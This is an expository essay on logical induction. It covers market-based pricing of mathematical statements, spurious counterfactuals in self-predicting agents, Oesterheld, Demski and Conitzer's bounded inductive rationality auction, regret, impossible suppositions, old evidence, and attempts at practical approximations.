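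The post proposes a market laid out like a hotel with infinitely many floors, with statements of n symbols on floor n. A trader on floor n may look only at the prices of statements with at most n symbols, from that day or earlier. It starts each day at the bottom, bets some of its money on each floor, leaves some there for the next day and carries the rest up. To price a statement of 20 symbols on day 5, the program has to solve at most 100 price problems, one for each floor and day. It can ignore longer statements, and it can compute the day-5 price much later if nobody asked for it that day.

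A disadvantage is that the price of a short conjecture can't depend on the prices of longer statements, which may include the most relevant lemmas. A more general version lets the designer choose which prices each batch of statements may depend on, as long as each batch depends on only finitely many others. The post reports further technical obstacles. Floor 20 alone could also hold an enormous number of statements.

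### Actions that the agent does not take

Some decisions depend on what another program will do. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, discusses FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. FairBot reads the other player's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate. With a limit on proof length, it either finds a proof or does not. Levine presents logical induction as one way to get a graded answer, because "the opponent cooperates" can have a price of 90 cents before there is a proof.

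Predicting one's own program is harder. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between option A, which pays 50 cents, and option B, which pays $1. It uses a logical inductor's conditional prices to estimate its payoff given each choice, then takes the option with the higher estimate. If the inductor is nearly certain that the agent will take A, the prices might be

- 0.1 cents for "the agent takes B",
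- 0.02 cents for "the agent takes B and receives $1".

The conditional price is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, so the agent expects only 20 cents from B and takes A. The second price is too low by 0.08 cents, but dividing by 0.1 cents turns this into an error of 80 cents. The closer the first price is to zero, the smaller the error needed to mislead the agent.

A trader with the correct estimate could buy one share of the second statement and sell 0.2 shares of the first, for a net cost of zero. It would gain 80 cents if the agent took B. But the agent takes A, so both shares are worthless and the trader gains nothing. The wrong estimate can therefore last forever. If the deductive process has already listed "if the agent takes B, it receives $1", traders can bet on that without risk. The problem arises when the agent can learn what B pays only by taking it, which it never does.

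*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) credits Garrabrant with pointing out this kind of failure. One remedy is to have the agent choose at random in, say, 1% of its decisions, so that bets on B are sometimes settled. This works for small payoffs, but a single random choice could be disastrous if one of the options is dangerous.

Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, describes a way to avoid the division (a Garrabrant inductor is a logical inductor):

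1. For each available action, the program gives that action to all the traders as an input, and they return their trading strategies.
2. It computes a separate list of prices for each action.
3. The agent estimates the payoff of each action from that action's list and takes the best one.
4. The traders' budgets from then on depend only on the trades they made for the action actually taken.

A trader with a good general rule for payoffs could earn money from its forecasts about A and bet that money on its forecasts about B. But a rival that makes the same forecasts about A and absurd ones about B would earn the same amount while the agent avoids B. Benson-Tilsen calls the scheme a natural baseline but says it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals", which are false conclusions about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

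### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld and colleagues use no probabilities for untaken actions. Their agent faces a series of decisions, each with a finite list of options. For each decision, it chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what reward the other options would have given. It uses hypotheses in place of experts or traders, and each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward.

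The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the hypothesis must have broken its promises. More exactly, the sum of (reward − promise) over the tests must tend to minus infinity over the rounds in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate.

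In the two-option problem, suppose the agent always takes A and estimates 0.5. The hypothesis "take B, which yields 1" predicts a reward above this estimate every time, so the agent has to test it. Each test yields exactly the predicted 1, so the sum stays at 0, and the agent may therefore estimate less than 1 only finitely often. After that, its estimate is always 1. Since its estimates cannot exceed its rewards on average, it has to take B in all but a vanishing share of its decisions.

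An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction in every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance. In one version, hypothesis i gets 1/(n·i²) in round n.

Suppose an honest hypothesis always bids 0.5, while hypothesis 2 promises 0.9 for an option that pays nothing. If hypothesis 2 has no money left after round 100, its allowance of 1/(4n) in round n lets it outbid the honest one again around round 739, and then around round 5,460. The agent keeps testing it, but less and less often. In total, the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by at most the total allowance, which is about 24 after a million rounds, or 0.000024 a round.

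The auction also takes much less computation than LIA, because the agent only has to find the highest bid and doesn't have to search for balancing prices. If the hypotheses need on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs g(t) times a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. Except in trivial cases, the agent can't be as fast as its hypotheses. If it were, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

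The agent also learns how to bet on digits of pi. Suppose that in round t it chooses between an option that pays the 2^t-th binary digit of pi and one that pays a known amount x. If the digits look random to anyone with the agent's computing power, the agent learns to take x when x is above 0.5 and the digit when x is below 0.5. The share of rounds in which it makes a mistake goes to zero.

### Rewards and regret

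This setting resembles a bandit problem with expert advice, in which an agent observes only the reward of the option it chose. Bandit methods are usually judged by their regret, which depends on what the other options would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which no agent can meet this standard without randomness. One option always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent takes, the other would have paid 0.5 more, so its regret grows by 0.5 in every round. Their criterion only requires the agent to learn to take the certain 0.5.

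A randomizing agent can make its average regret go to zero if its random numbers are independent of the problem. But low regret is not always desirable. Suppose that p is the probability that the agent takes option 1, that option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and that option 2 pays p/4 more than option 1. The agent's expected reward is then

1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4.

The agent earns 0.75 if it always takes option 1 and 0.25 if it never does. Its regret, p²/4, is 0.25 in the first case and 0 in the second. An agent that minimizes regret would therefore earn a third of what it could.

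Oesterheld and colleagues also consider two such agents playing a game against each other. For any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself by a fixed choice, they construct two agents whose play converges to something arbitrarily close to it. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one such outcome. But the proof relies on agents designed to suit each other, so it doesn't show that agents built independently would cooperate.

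The auction updates each hypothesis's wealth after every reward, so, like a Bayesian mixture, it needs prompt feedback. It also ignores how a choice affects later decisions, which seems risky for an agent that has to keep testing promises of high reward, since some mistakes are irreversible. And the criterion does not yield coherent probabilities for statements. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a modified version could, and conjecture that logical inductors with pseudorandom choices could be used to construct their kind of agent.

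### Impossible suppositions

If an agent's program always outputs A, then "the program outputs B" is mathematically false, so asking what would happen if it output B means supposing something impossible. Mathematicians also ask such questions. Garrabrant and colleagues use Fermat's last theorem as an example. A mathematician who was asked in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false might have mentioned the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. After the theorem was proved in 1994, supposing it false contradicted known mathematics, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, including 1 = 2.

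A logical inductor can give useful answers about what a false statement would imply until that statement is refuted. Suppose "Fermat's last theorem is false" costs 2 cents and "it is false and the unusual curves exist" costs 1.9 cents. The conditional price of the curves is then 1.9/2, or 95 cents. Traders can keep the two prices consistent as long as there are plausible worlds in which the theorem is false. Garrabrant and colleagues expect the answers to be reasonable if the proof takes a long time to appear, but have not proved this. Once the proof is known, both prices tend to zero and their ratio may become meaningless, as in the two-option problem.

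An agent might still want to use the earlier prices. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* discusses a stranger who made a commitment without knowing whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. If it was even, the stranger would ask the agent for $10. If it was odd, the stranger would pay the agent $100, provided that the agent would have paid the $10 had the digit been even. The digit turns out to be even, and the stranger asks for the $10. At the earlier probability of 50%, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 on average, so an agent that still acts on that probability pays.

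For this, the agent needs to know what it would have believed earlier about a digit it may never have considered. The hotel market is meant to provide that belief. The post suggests letting the earlier self think for a time proportional to the length of the question. That is far too short to calculate the trillionth digit but long enough to see that 206,892,346 is even, so the agent would keep its money in a bet about that number.

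### Old evidence

Astronomers knew long before Einstein that Newton's theory did not fully explain the orbit of Mercury. General relativity explained it fully, and physicists counted this strongly in its favour. An ideal Bayesian could not have counted old evidence in favour of a new theory this way, because it would have had the theory among its hypotheses from the start and used the evidence as soon as it arrived.

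LIA handles this somewhat better because it adds traders over time. A trader that enters on day 1,000 can look for patterns in everything proved so far and bet on them. But it earns no money for fitting old facts, so it starts with only the small weight set by its place in the list. A trader that is already rich can do more by testing one more rule against the old data each day and betting its money on any rule that fits.

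Garrabrant and colleagues say logical inductors solve the problem of old evidence only in "a weak sense". They think a strong solution would have to explain how to come up with theories such as Einstein's, whereas a logical inductor finds its patterns by running through all efficient programs.

### Fewer traders and approximate prices

Garrabrant and colleagues compare LIA with Solomonoff's predictor, which is also impractical. They note that Solomonoff's basic idea of rewarding accurate experts and penalizing complicated ones is now common in statistics and machine learning, and they hope that the idea of traders correcting a shared set of prices will prove similarly useful. They suggest trying it in a limited domain, using traders that run in constant or linear time and gradient descent to find prices at which little trading occurs.

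Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the prices slightly in the direction that most reduces some measure of error, such as the squared number of shares that the traders want to buy or sell. For the two forecasters who together buy 0.525 − 0.75p shares, starting at p = 0.5 with a step size of 0.5 gives prices of 0.613, 0.662 and 0.683, which approach 0.7. Even with many statements, each step requires only the traders' formulas and their slopes.

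Gradient descent can get stuck, however. The trader that bets on χ ("my price today is below 0.5") demands exactly one share at every price up to 0.49. At a price of 0.40, a slight change doesn't affect its demand, so the gradient is zero. A simpler rule, which raises the price by one cent for each share demanded, would reach 0.50 in ten steps starting from 0.40. Even with a good search for prices, a market with few traders would miss many patterns.

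In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that the usefulness of such a market "remains to be tested", and there still seems to be no published test of one. Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python*, written for "simplicity over efficiency", implements LIA, but the user has to supply one trading algorithm per day because listing all programs would be impractical. In its example, after one observation, "the sky is blue" has a probability of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has a probability of 0. After a second observation, the two probabilities are swapped. The criterion permits such early contradictions, and a two-day example cannot show whether the prices would become useful.

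Dragonevskiy's experiment comes closest to a practical test. It trained a language model against an arbitrage trader, with mixed results, but did not involve a market. Theorists regard the method more highly, and *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls it the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty.
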